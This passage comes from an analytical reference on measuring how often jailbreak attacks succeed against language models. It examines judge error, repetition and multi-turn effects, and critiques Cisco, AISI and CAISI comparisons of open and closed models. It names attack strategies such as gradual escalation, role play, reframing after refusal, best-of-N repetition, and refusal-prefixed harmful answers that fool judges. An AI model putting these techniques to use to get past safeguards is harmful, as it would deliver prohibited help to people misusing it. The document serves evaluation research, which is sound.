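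To create a 60-point gap, a judge would therefore have to be wrong about, for example, 30% of the attempts on each model, making only misses on one and only false alarms on the other. If the true rate were 50% for both models, the measured rates would be 20% and 80%. A judge with 80% accuracy on both models could create a gap of at most 40 points. A 60-point gap is even harder to create if attacks rarely succeed. With a true rate of 10%, misses can lower a measured rate by only 10 points, so the judge would also have to raise false alarms on more than half of the other model's failed attacks.

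### Correcting a measured rate

Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For model A this is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, and for model B it is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5, so the false gap disappears.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for language-model judges in general. Testers estimate the TPR and FPR from a sample of responses that people have also labelled. For a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, a measured rate of 30% would correspond to a true rate of zero. Lee and colleagues calculate that testers would need about 200 labelled responses for a margin of error of ±5 percentage points in that case, even with unlimited test data.

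The correction is unreliable when a judge can barely tell successes from failures. If TPR − FPR is 0.1, a 2-point error in the measured rate becomes a 20-point error in the corrected one.

Testers also need to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows why, using biology questions from MMLU-Pro with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a judge's verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same pair of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, because the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. Using separate error rates brought the estimated gap close to zero, but with a margin of error too wide to be useful. The test did not involve safety, but the same arithmetic applies to attacks.

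### Judges that treat models differently

Plenty of evidence shows that judges make different errors on different models. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) ran two widely used judges on more than 5 million responses. The judges' success rates differed by up to 24% depending on the model, even though all four models compared were derived from Mistral 7B.

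Chouldechova and colleagues describe a larger effect in earlier research on Claude models. One attack's measured success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a judge that followed fixed rules, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge. Changing the judge reversed the order of the two models and shifted the gap between them by 44 points. The researchers also noticed that both kinds of judge often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful, which rarely happened with other models.

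A model's style can also mislead a judge. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed sentences to 600 otherwise unchanged responses. When a token refusal came before a harmful answer, GPT-4o-mini reversed 19.9% of its correct verdicts, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed 0.4%. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake on 39% of the answers from Vicuna-13B but 8% of those from GPT-4. Telling it to ignore tone and framing reduced its overall reversal rate from 19.9% to 1.7%, so better grading instructions can remove much of the problem. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that rewriting responses as stories raised one judge's rate of missed harmful responses by 24 percentage points.

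The effect of length is less consistent. *When Safety Becomes an Outlier* (2026) found that longer refusals received slightly higher harmfulness scores, with a correlation of 0.21. But Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier finding that measured attack success fell as models wrote more. They suspect judge error, because adding text to the end of a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless.

Language models used as judges may also favour their own responses. *Play Favorites* (2025) found this self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Llama 3 8B rated its own responses too low. *UDA* (2025) reports self-preference from −38% to +90%, depending on the judge, on Arena-Hard, a test of answer quality. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the bias even when judges used detailed marking criteria. The evidence is weaker for safety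 tests. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests child safety, found no strong tendency for judges to be lenient towards their own model families.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives the most pessimistic assessment of automated judges. People labelled 6,642 responses that one judge had flagged as harmful, and agreed that 1,437 of them (22%) were harmful. On a balanced sample of these responses, four other judges did little better than chance. One of them correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Because the sample included only flagged responses, it left out the many obvious refusals that judges usually get right, so accuracy across a whole test would probably be much higher.

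Rankings of models can survive a change of judge even when the rates do not. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen and colleagues used three judges to score eight attacks on three small models. The averages across the attacks are:

| Judge | Llama 2-7B | Qwen3-8B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 44.8% | 73.5% | 86.8% |
| Trained classifier | 14.8% | 17.8% | 27.5% |
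| Language model with marking criteria | 10.0% | 23.3% | 47.3% |

All three judges rank the models in the same order, although the gap between the most and least vulnerable ranges from 13 to 42 points depending on the judge. Three models are too few to show that such agreement is typical, and the Claude results show that it does not always occur. Still, a difference between models is more credible when it appears with several different judges than when it depends on one.

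### Weak attackers and broken attacks

A success rate depends on the attacker as well as the model. An automated attacker might tell the furniture shop's assistant about the scratched lamp but give a different purchase date each time. A less capable assistant could miss the inconsistency and write the discount code, while a more capable one could notice it and refuse. The more capable assistant has resisted this attacker, but it might give in to one whose story was consistent.

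Panfilov and colleagues found that an attack's success depends on how the attacker's capability compares with the target's. Weak attackers can therefore make capable models look more resistant than they are, which could hide evidence for the view that susceptibility is a byproduct of instruction following. This is a concern for Chang and colleagues' comparison of open-weight models, which used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, as both attacker and scorer. Using one model in both roles is also a problem because an attacker that stops when its own scorer reports success will tend to stop at responses the scorer has wrongly marked as successes. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping the final judge separate from the one that guides the attack.

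An attack can also fail for technical reasons. Beyer and colleagues found that mishandling invisible spaces reduced the success of one automated attack on Llama-2-7B by 28%. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the same attack succeeded on 71% to 85% of goals in several reasonable setups with a system prompt, but only 47% without one. A tester who made such a mistake with one model but not another could wrongly conclude that the first was safer.

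The choice of attack matters most when a developer has trained the model to resist that attack. Beyer and colleagues describe a model trained to resist one automated attack. It also resisted similar attacks fairly well but remained susceptible to an attacker model that reworded requests. Testing it only with the familiar attack would exaggerate the benefit of the training.

People may find weaknesses that automated attackers miss. *One-Shot is Enough* (2025) cites tests of a defence that blocked several single-turn attacks every time, while people using multi-turn attacks succeeded 70.4% of the time. Both the attacker and the number of messages changed, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from human skill and how much from using several messages.

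### More tries, more successes

If an attacker has a chance *p* of succeeding on each independent try, the chance of failing *K* times in a row is (1 − p)^K. So the chance of at least one success is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

| Chance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 90 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 60% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | almost 100% |

Two equally resistant models could therefore appear nearly 60 points apart if one is tested with a single try per goal and the other with 90. Even when both models get the same number of tries, that number affects the size of the gap. If each try has a 5% chance of succeeding against one model and a 20% chance against the other, the gap is 15 points after one try, 49 after ten and only 1 after 90.

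Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison of two attacks, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The better-scoring attack could use the best of 392 responses to each request, while the other had only one. The researchers argue that the two rates measure different things and can't show which attack is more effective.

The formula overstates the effect of repetition when some goals are much harder than others. If an attack always succeeds on one goal in five and never on the rest, the success rate is 20% after any number of tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled Llama 2's responses 49 times under different settings, the single-try rate stayed at about 20% under most of them. But making the output more random raised the chance of at least one success, because it gave more of the requests a small chance of working. So two models with the same single-try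 rate may differ considerably once an attacker can keep trying.

Repetition can be an effective attack by itself. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2-7B 50 unmodified harmful requests once each, none succeeded, according to the language-model judge. When they sent each request 100 times, half succeeded at least once according to the same judge, and an informal check by hand gave about 42%. Chouldechova and colleagues got 83% with 50 repetitions on the same model, using much more random output and the set of requests that included the question about dating apps. The best of the 17 specialised attacks in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

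More tries also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses as successful attacks, then over 90 tries per goal it will report a false success for about 60% of the goals, even if no attack works. A false alarm rate of 1% on one model and zero on another can therefore create a 60-point gap when testers count goals this way, whereas only a very bad judge could create that gap when each attempt was judged and counted separately.

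*A Coin Flip for Safety* found this kind of inflation in an attack called Best-of-N, which can make up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

### Is a conversation more than repeated tries?

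A multi-turn attack also gives the attacker several chances, which may be the only reason it succeeds more often than a single message. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that multi-turn methods differ in how many turns and strategies they allow, so one method may have a higher success rate than another simply because it allows more of them.

Suppose a customer sends the furniture shop's assistant five messages, each with a 5% chance of getting a discount code. If earlier messages make no difference, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, which is the same as for five separate conversations. But if each small concession makes the next message more effective, the chances might rise from 5% to 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%:

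1 − (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.75) ≈ 56%

The extra 33 points would be the effect of the conversation itself. Such an effect is plausible because, in the many-shot experiments, earlier harmful replies made another one more likely. An earlier refusal might make a harmful reply less likely, and then the customer would do better to start again.

Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, gave eight models the same disguised harmful requests both as a single message and split over several. They tested 382 examples and labelled the responses by hand. The split version succeeded 24.1% of the time and the single message 21.0%. If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of this difference would be about 3 points, so it could easily be chance. When they counted only attacks that the model had understood, the gap widened to 36.1%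 against 28.7%.

The split and single-message versions often succeeded on different requests. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when split and 8.3% only as a single message. With GPT-3.5, every request that worked when split also worked as a single message, and a third of the successes worked only as a single message. Gibbs and colleagues conclude that developers need to test both forms. Some of this mismatch would occur even if the form made no difference, because an attack that works once may fail when repeated. Opus's results are lopsided enough to suggest that the form matters, but with fewer than 50 examples per model on average, they are not strong evidence.

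Gibbs and colleagues' attacker sent a prepared request in pieces, without adapting to the model's replies. The experiment therefore shows that splitting a request adds little on average, but it doesn't measure how much an attacker gains by adapting. Ha, Kim and colleagues took conversations that people had used to manipulate models and rewrote each one as a single message (*M2S*, a later version of *One-Shot is Enough*). The rewritten attacks remained effective, so a model need not make a series of concessions for them to work, although the human attackers may have needed the conversations to find them.

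A direct test would give the single-message attacker as many tries as the conversation has turns, and let it learn from each refusal. In Gibbs and colleagues' experiment, that attacker had one try, and a second would have needed to raise its success rate by only about 3 points to match the split version. Without this control, a higher success rate for multi-turn attacks is weak evidence that a model's helpfulness makes it give in to pressure. A model that ignored all earlier messages would show the same pattern if each message had a small chance of working.

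## The comparison of open-weight models that pointed to developers' priorities

In Cisco's November 2025 comparison of eight open-weight models, Chang and colleagues attacked every model both with single messages and in conversations. They concluded that the developers' priorities and alignment strategies significantly influenced how well the models resisted, which is close to the effort view. The gaps between the models are too large to ignore, although a comparison across developers is weak evidence about causes.

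### One message or a whole conversation

For the single-turn test, the researchers sent each model the same 1,024 prompts from Cisco's private collection, with no follow-up. For the multi-turn test, they chose 96 prohibited goals, such as stealing data or spreading misinformation. An attacker model tried five strategies for each goal: gradual escalation, splitting a request into parts, role play, deliberate ambiguity, and reframing a request after a refusal. The conversations averaged five to ten turns.

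The last column of the table shows the lowest and highest success rates among the five strategies.

| Model | Developer | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Gap (points) | Range across strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 21.97% | 92.78% | 70.8 | 89–95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 16.70% | 87.02% | 70.3 | 82–91% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 12.70% | 86.18% | 73.5 | 82–89% |
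| DeepSeek v3.1 | DeepSeek | 18.07% | 79.65% | 61.6 | 71–87% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 6.35% | 54.20% | 47.9 | 49–61% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu AI | 7.42% | 48.36% | 40.9 | 46–50% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 6.35% | 39.66% | 33.3 | 36–43% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Google | 15.33% | 25.86% | 10.5 | 20–33% |

The average attack success rate rose from 13.11% with one message to 64.21% in conversation. Cisco describes the increase as two- to tenfold, though its figures give 1.7 times for Gemma and 8.5 times for Phi-4. Some of the increase probably comes from the extra chances a conversation gives an attacker, which the study did not control for.

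The models ranked in nearly the same order under all five strategies. Mistral Large 2 was always the easiest to attack, Gemma the hardest and gpt-oss-20b the second hardest. So the differences between models don't come from some being weak against one particular strategy.

The number of conversations behind the rates is less clear. Chang and colleagues report 499 "across all models". Pairing each of the 96 goals with each of the five strategies would give 480 conversations, so 499 could be roughly the number for each model. If it is the total, each model had only about 62. The published rates can't show which reading is right, because they are not whole-number shares of 480 or 499. Gemma's rate of 30.55% for one strategy requires at least 275 scored items, but each strategy had only 96 goals. The researchers may have repeated conversations or scored individual replies.

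With 62 conversations per model, a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, compared with 4 or 5 points with 480 conversations. Either way, the 67-point gap between Mistral Large 2 and Gemma is far too large to be due to chance, though the 6.5-point gap between Qwen and DeepSeek might be.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was both attacker and scorer. If it gave one verdict per conversation, it would have to be wrong about a third of the time on both Mistral Large 2 and Gemma for its errors to explain the whole gap between them. If it checked every reply and ended the conversation as soon as it flagged one, much smaller error rates could be enough, because each reply would be another chance to flag one by mistake.

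The single-turn results have some outside support. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-20b refused 96.0% to 98.2% of requests in the company's own jailbreak tests, and Cisco's single-message attacks on the model failed 93.65% of the time. Chang and colleagues cite no similar check on the multi-turn results.

### What the developers had written

Chang and colleagues judged companies' priorities partly from the technical reports and model cards they publish about their models. Meta told developers using its models that they were "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case". Google described "rigorous safety protocols" for Gemma. The researchers concluded that Google had invested in alignment that lasts through a conversation, while Meta, Mistral and Alibaba had released highly capable models and expected the businesses deploying them to add protection.

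One of their explanations fits the byproduct view better. They suggest that Alibaba's instruction training for Qwen favours helpfulness and breadth, and that attackers can exploit this by presenting a request as research or fiction. However, they did not measure any model's helpfulness, and their results by strategy give the suggestion little support. If it were right, the two strategies closest to what they describe, role play and reframing after a refusal, would be expected to succeed more often against Qwen than the other three. They succeeded slightly less often, at 84.29% and 81.75% compared with 86.69% to 89.33%.

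Cisco also sells protection against such attacks. The tool that ran the tests is part of its AI Defense product, according to its own summary, and in the study it urges organisations to consider buying AI security products. Cisco therefore has a reason to emphasise high success rates. It has no obvious reason to favour Google over Meta, so its commercial interest gives less reason to doubt the ranking than to doubt the general warning.

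More seriously, the argument is partly circular. Chang and colleagues say they inferred the developers' priorities from their own tests as well as from the developers' documents. If a high success rate helps show that a developer put capability first, that priority can't also explain the high success rate.

The researchers say that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft reported steps to reduce malicious fine-tuning, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not acknowledge safety or security in their technical reports. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 51.7% of the time on average against the first group's models and 86.2% against the second's. This fits the view that susceptibility depends on how much effort developers put into safety. But of the 35 possible groups of three among these seven models, three average at least 86.2%, so a split this uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

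Llama 3.3 does not fit the pattern, because attacks succeeded against it 87.02% of the time despite Meta's reported safety work. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers count Meta among the developers that put capability first, citing the remark about the driver's seat. If Meta is moved to that group, the four models in that group are the four most vulnerable. But the documents support either placement, and someone who had not seen the success rates probably would not have known which to choose.

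Steps against malicious fine-tuning, which means retraining a downloaded model so that it stops refusing, are also an odd measure of effort here. A developer could do a lot to guard against such retraining without teaching the model to keep refusing over ten messages.

The clearest evidence of little effort on safety is Mistral Large 2's model card, in which Mistral AI calls the model a "quick demonstration" of what fine-tuning can achieve and says it has no moderation mechanisms. But "moderation" may refer to filters outside the model, and the model probably had some trained refusals, since Cisco's single-message attacks failed against it 78% of the time.

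The model was also old. According to Mistral AI's page *Mistral Large 2.0*, it dates from July 2024 and was retired in March 2025, more than seven months before Cisco published its study. Mistral may have cared about safety as much as other developers did but had older methods to work with.

### The smallest model came out best

Gemma-3-1B matters most to Cisco's argument because the researchers present it as the model whose developer had invested in multi-turn alignment. But it has only about 1 billion parameters, and they tested no harmless conversations to check whether it could do what the attackers wanted.

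Frequent refusals can't easily explain Gemma's result. A model that refuses readily should do well against single messages, but Gemma failed on 157 of the 1,024, compared with 65 each for Phi-4 and gpt-oss-20b. In a breakdown that apparently covers the single messages, attacks that manipulate the context succeeded 33.7% of the time against Gemma, compared with 35.8% against Mistral Large 2 and 5.1% against gpt-oss-20b.

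These figures also count against Cisco's suggestion that Gemma has stronger basic safeguards. Chang and colleagues based this partly on the small gap between Gemma's single-turn and multi-turn attack success rates, but a high single-turn rate makes that gap smaller. If single messages had succeeded against Gemma only 6.35% of the time, as they did against gpt-oss-20b, the gap would have almost doubled to 19.5 points, even though Gemma would have been safer. The researchers acknowledge that a small gap may result from a weaker single-turn defence and a stronger multi-turn one.

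Gemma may lose track of long conversations, which could explain its results. It could answer a single prohibited question well enough to count as a failure, but a gradual attack might not work if the model forgot what it had agreed to three messages earlier. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the results at least as well as careful multi-turn training does.

A larger model from the same family did much worse in another test. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) used an automated attack that explores several lines of conversation, and the attack succeeded every time against Gemma 3 12B, in 1.1 turns on average. The attack differed from Cisco's, so the two success rates aren't comparable. Still, if Google's priorities explain the 1-billion-parameter model's resistance, it is surprising that a model twelve times the size, from the same developer and generation, failed almost immediately.

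The test results fit Cisco's view of OpenAI better. The gpt-oss models were among the most resistant in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, as gpt-oss-20b was in Cisco's conversations. Because the two tests used different attacks, together they are better evidence that OpenAI's training made a difference than either result alone.

### Ranking the models by size

Size predicts Cisco's multi-turn results very well if we count only active parameters, the ones a model uses to compute each token. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, these are a small part of the total. DeepSeek v3.1, for instance, has about 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token.

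| Model | Multi-turn success | Active parameters (billions) | Total parameters (billions) | Developer's documents, according to Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 92.78% | 123 | 123 | No mention of safety |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.02% | 70 | 70 | Reported safety steps |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.18% | 32 | 32 | No mention of safety |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 79.65% | 37 | 671 | No mention of safety |
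| Phi-4 | 54.20% | 14 | 14 | Reported safety steps |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 48.36% | 12 | 106 | Tested safety, saw "room for improvement" |
| gpt-oss-20b | 39.66% | 3.6 | 21 | Reported safety steps |
| Gemma-3-1B | 25.86% | 1 | 1 | Reported safety steps |

If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, Spearman's rank correlation between the two orderings is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

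Ranking the models by active parameters gives the same order as ranking them by success rate, except that Qwen and DeepSeek swap places. The squared rank differences therefore sum to 2, and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/504, or about 0.98. For total parameters, the sum is 32 and the correlation is about 0.62. These correlations are this reference's own calculations from approximate parameter counts. Cisco did not rank the models by size.

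Only 8 of the 40,320 possible orderings of eight models would agree this closely with a ranking chosen in advance. But nobody chose ranking by active parameters in advance, and the choice matters, because the correlation is much weaker for total parameters. The result needs to be tested on other models.

If the pattern is real, it has at least three possible explanations. Models with more active parameters may follow a manipulator's instructions better, which would fit the byproduct view. Smaller models may give in just as often but lose track of the conversation or write answers too poor to count. Or the developers whose small models happened to be in the comparison may have done more safety work. Cisco's data can't distinguish between these explanations, because the four models with the most active parameters are also the four whose developers Cisco describes as putting capability first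 or saying nothing about safety.

Single-turn results provide a small clue, because the larger models also tended to be easier to attack with one message, where losing track of a conversation can't be the reason. The correlation between single-turn attack success and active parameters is about 0.69 for all eight models and 0.90 without Gemma. Gemma did worse than its size would predict against single messages but best of the eight in conversation.

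*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* gives reason to doubt that size is the cause. Gemma 3 12B, with 12 billion parameters, did as badly as any of the far larger models. Attacks on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 succeeded 97% of the time, but only 42% of the time when it used a "thinking" mode to reason before answering. Both versions have the same number of parameters, so something other than size accounts for the difference.

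Chang and colleagues recommend comparing models of different sizes from the same family, such as gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, but testers would still need to know whether both sizes received the same safety training.

### Looking for effort outside the attack results

The best independent evidence of effort would be a record of each developer's safety work, such as the number of hostile conversations in the training data, the computing power used for safety training, and the hours testers spent attacking the model before release. Someone who had not seen any attack results could rank the developers by effort, then compare the ranking with the attacks' success rates.

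Developers rarely publish enough safety results for this kind of comparison. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked for safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The firm found a published result that matched a specific model for 31 releases, and only nine of those results were available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

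The companies may have run tests privately, so a lack of published results is weak evidence of low effort. A published result is not very strong evidence of high effort either, because testing a model for safety takes much less work than making it safe. Disclosure is at least a measure independent of the outcome, but it may reflect a company's habits more than its training.

Outside ratings of companies have a similar weakness. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks, some of which lack numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. A framework applies to a whole company, but results can vary widely within one, as they did for Google's two Gemma models. Any rating that gives credit for resisting jailbreaks would also reintroduce the circularity.

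The UK's AI Security Institute measures a system's resistance by how long its experts need to break it. They spent seven hours or more on one leading system, about 40 times as long as they had needed for another. They could break the weaker system with a publicly known vulnerability, but had to invent a new attack for the stronger one.

Expert time can reveal a difference between systems that final success rates miss. The institute's attacks eventually worked about equally well on both systems. But the hours attackers spend measure how resistant a system is, so using them to show that its developer worked hard would again be circular.

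AISI's evidence is more useful because AISI partners with developers and knows something about what they changed. The developers added safety training and monitoring, and put more work into finding and fixing attacks that succeed across many requests. This is independent evidence of effort, although AISI does not quantify it. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, so the 40-fold difference probably overstates progress in other areas.

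AISI also compared different kinds of request within the same system, and the results are harder for the byproduct view to explain. Experts needed much longer to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse than its safeguards against other misuse. A model is about equally helpful and equally good at following instructions whatever the subject, so developers' decisions about what to defend can explain the difference more easily than either trait can. But part of the difference may arise because, as AISI notes, subjects with few harmless uses are easier to defend without getting in the way of honest users.

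Another sign of effort is whether a developer fixes a weakness after it becomes public. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the research organisation FAR.AI. The model refused every harmful request they made directly, but a published attack on an earlier DeepSeek model still worked every time without changes and took about 15 minutes of effort.

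This is also an attack result, but it is more direct evidence of a developer's effort than a success rate is. The attack was public, so DeepSeek could have trained the new model against it, but apparently it either didn't or failed. The model kept nearly all of its usual ability while under attack, so its perfect record on direct requests wasn't due to a lack of ability. A tester could check many developers this way by recording which published attacks still work on their next release.

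### Training or filters?

Some of the effort that AISI describes goes into software around the model. A filter can block a request before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. The byproduct view is about the model itself, and a filter can make a system safer without changing how the model responds to manipulation.

Suppose 50% of manipulators can get the furniture shop's assistant to write a discount code it shouldn't, but a separate program blocks 90% of those codes. Then 5% of manipulators get their discount. A rival shop has no such program, and 20% of manipulators succeed with its assistant. Manipulators succeed four times as often at the rival shop, even though its model is much harder to manipulate.

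Tests of open-weight models normally leave such filters out, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. Cisco's comparison is therefore more informative about the models themselves than a comparison of finished products would be, although the researchers reached some of the models through online services and may not have known about every filter. If Meta concentrated on separate tools for businesses to add, Cisco tested Llama 3.3 without the part that Meta had worked on most. Meta could then have made a considerable effort even though the model itself remained easy to manipulate.

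Developers of open-weight models may also have less reason to spend money on refusals. AISI notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove refusals once the weights are public, and that the developer can't fix copies people have already downloaded. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, nevertheless said it had trained its GLM-5.3 model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Critics told the journalists Baptista and Chen in August 2026 that such safeguards are harder to enforce after release.

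Government tests of Chinese and American models show how much the distinction matters. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a common jailbreak got DeepSeek's most secure model to answer 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow planted commands as agents based on the American models.

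Scoring is unlikely to explain gaps this large. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives similar ranges, 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. It also reports that CAISI ran the models from their weights, without the developers' online services. That can't be right for GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, whose weights are not public. NIST's announcement gives one combined figure for the American models, so we can't compare DeepSeek with gpt-oss alone, which is also open-weight.

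The announcement was also openly political. It quotes the US commerce secretary saying that American AI "dominates", and describes the tests as a response to a presidential plan. These political ties are a reason to look closely at how CAISI set up its comparisons, just as Cisco's products are a reason to look closely at Cisco's study.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the setup more clearly. For the security tests, CAISI ran the American models with their developers' filters on and the Chinese open-weight models without added filters, as people would normally encounter them. But when an American model does better in such a test, its training, its filters or both could be responsible.

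Comparing the Chinese models with each other avoids that problem. GLM-5.2 resisted automated attempts to hijack agents for longer than the other open-weight models, and none of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked it. It was about as capable as DeepSeek V4 Pro, scoring 91.4% to DeepSeek's 90.4% on GPQA Diamond and 75.3% to 73.6% on a test of fixing software. So two models without filters can be almost equally capable and still differ in how well they resist hijacking.

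The effort view would predict this result if Z.ai had worked harder on resistance than DeepSeek. However, Z.ai published no results of its own for agent security or safeguards, so anyone judging effort by disclosure would have rated its effort low. CAISI also did not compare how well the two models follow instructions, though their similar capability makes a huge difference less likely.

GLM-5.2's resistance was also uneven. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even under a public jailbreak, but none of ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software but had no openly malicious purpose. It answered fewer sensitive biological questions than other Chinese models, though many more than the American ones. Z.ai may have trained it more to recognise malicious wording than to recognise harmful tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*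 (2026) reports that the safeguards on Moonshot AI's newer model similarly did not stop it from trying to develop such attacks.

To measure the American models' full capabilities, CAISI used versions of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the filters switched off and the trained refusals left in place. Running the jailbreak and hijacking tests on those versions would show how much of the American advantage comes from training rather than filters.

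## Whether more capable models resist better

More capable models usually follow instructions better. If following instructions well makes a model easier to manipulate, the most capable models should tend to be the least resistant. Comparing large and small models from one developer is a fairer test of this than comparing models from rival developers, and Cisco's second study includes several such model families.

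### Large and small models from one developer

In May 2026, Conley and Chang reported tests of 15 closed models, whose parameters the developers keep private. Their attacker used the same five conversational strategies as Cisco's earlier study of open-weight models.

| Developer | Model | Multi-turn attack success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 24.68% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Mini | 12.18% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Nano | 12.61% |
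| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 23.50% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.20% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.36% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.16% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.97% |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.53% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 73.35% |
| Amazon | Nova Lite | 28.87% |
| Amazon | Nova Micro | 30.85% |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | 7.89% |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 88.30% |
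| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 43.47% |

OpenAI's results appear to fit the byproduct view, because attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded about twice as often as attacks on its smaller versions, Mini and Nano. But attacks on Anthropic's three Claude 4.5 models all succeeded between 11% and 14% of the time, and the largest, Opus, resisted slightly better than the other two. Amazon's newer Nova 2 Lite resisted far better than the company's two older models.

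The OpenAI result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study doesn't establish that the three model sizes had the same safety training. It also has no matched harmless conversations, so it can't rule out that Mini and Nano sometimes tried to comply and failed.

Inability is a less likely explanation for Nova 2 Lite, because single-message attacks succeeded against it about 34% of the time. All three Amazon models resisted attacks better in conversation than in single messages. But the two tests used different material, and Cisco had chosen some of its single messages for their high success rates, so the results don't show that conversation made the models safer.

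Cisco's 2025 study attributed much of the difference between models to developers' priorities. Cisco's emphasis has since changed, and Conley and Chang stress that even the leading companies' models remain vulnerable to persistent attackers. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* describes multi-turn vulnerability as "a structural property of the current frontier", present in both open and closed models. That phrase is the news site's, but the new study does use "structural" for its finding that single-turn and multi-turn tests rank the models differently.

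The two views are compatible. A weakness that all models share could explain why none of the 15 had a success rate of zero, but it can't explain why the rates ranged from 8% to 88%.

### How much evidence 466 attacks provide

Conley and Chang ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks, about 466 per model, and calculated their margins of error as if every attack were independent. But the attacks came from only 1,456 conversations, about 97 per model. Attacks within one conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together, for example because they share an easy goal, so they provide less information than attacks from separate conversations would.

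A standard formula estimates how many independent attacks would be equally informative:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here *n* is the number of attacks, *m* is the number per conversation (about 4.8), and ρ measures how similar the outcomes are within a conversation. ρ is 0 if the outcomes are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The study doesn't report ρ, so the table uses three possible values. The last two columns give the 95% margin of error for the gap between two models.

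| ρ | Effective attacks per model | GPT-5.4 and Mini (gap of 12.5 points) | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 (gap of 5.0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 466 | ±4.9 | ±4.4 |
| 0.5 | 161 | ±8.4 | ±7.5 |
| 1 | 97 | ±10.8 | ±9.6 |

The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mini is probably real even in the worst case, though the true difference could be from 2 to 23 points. The gap between the two Opus models is just outside the margin of error if all the attacks were independent, and well inside it otherwise. The differences among the Claude 4.5 models are even smaller, so they are no real evidence that size helps or hurts resistance.

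### Turning reasoning on

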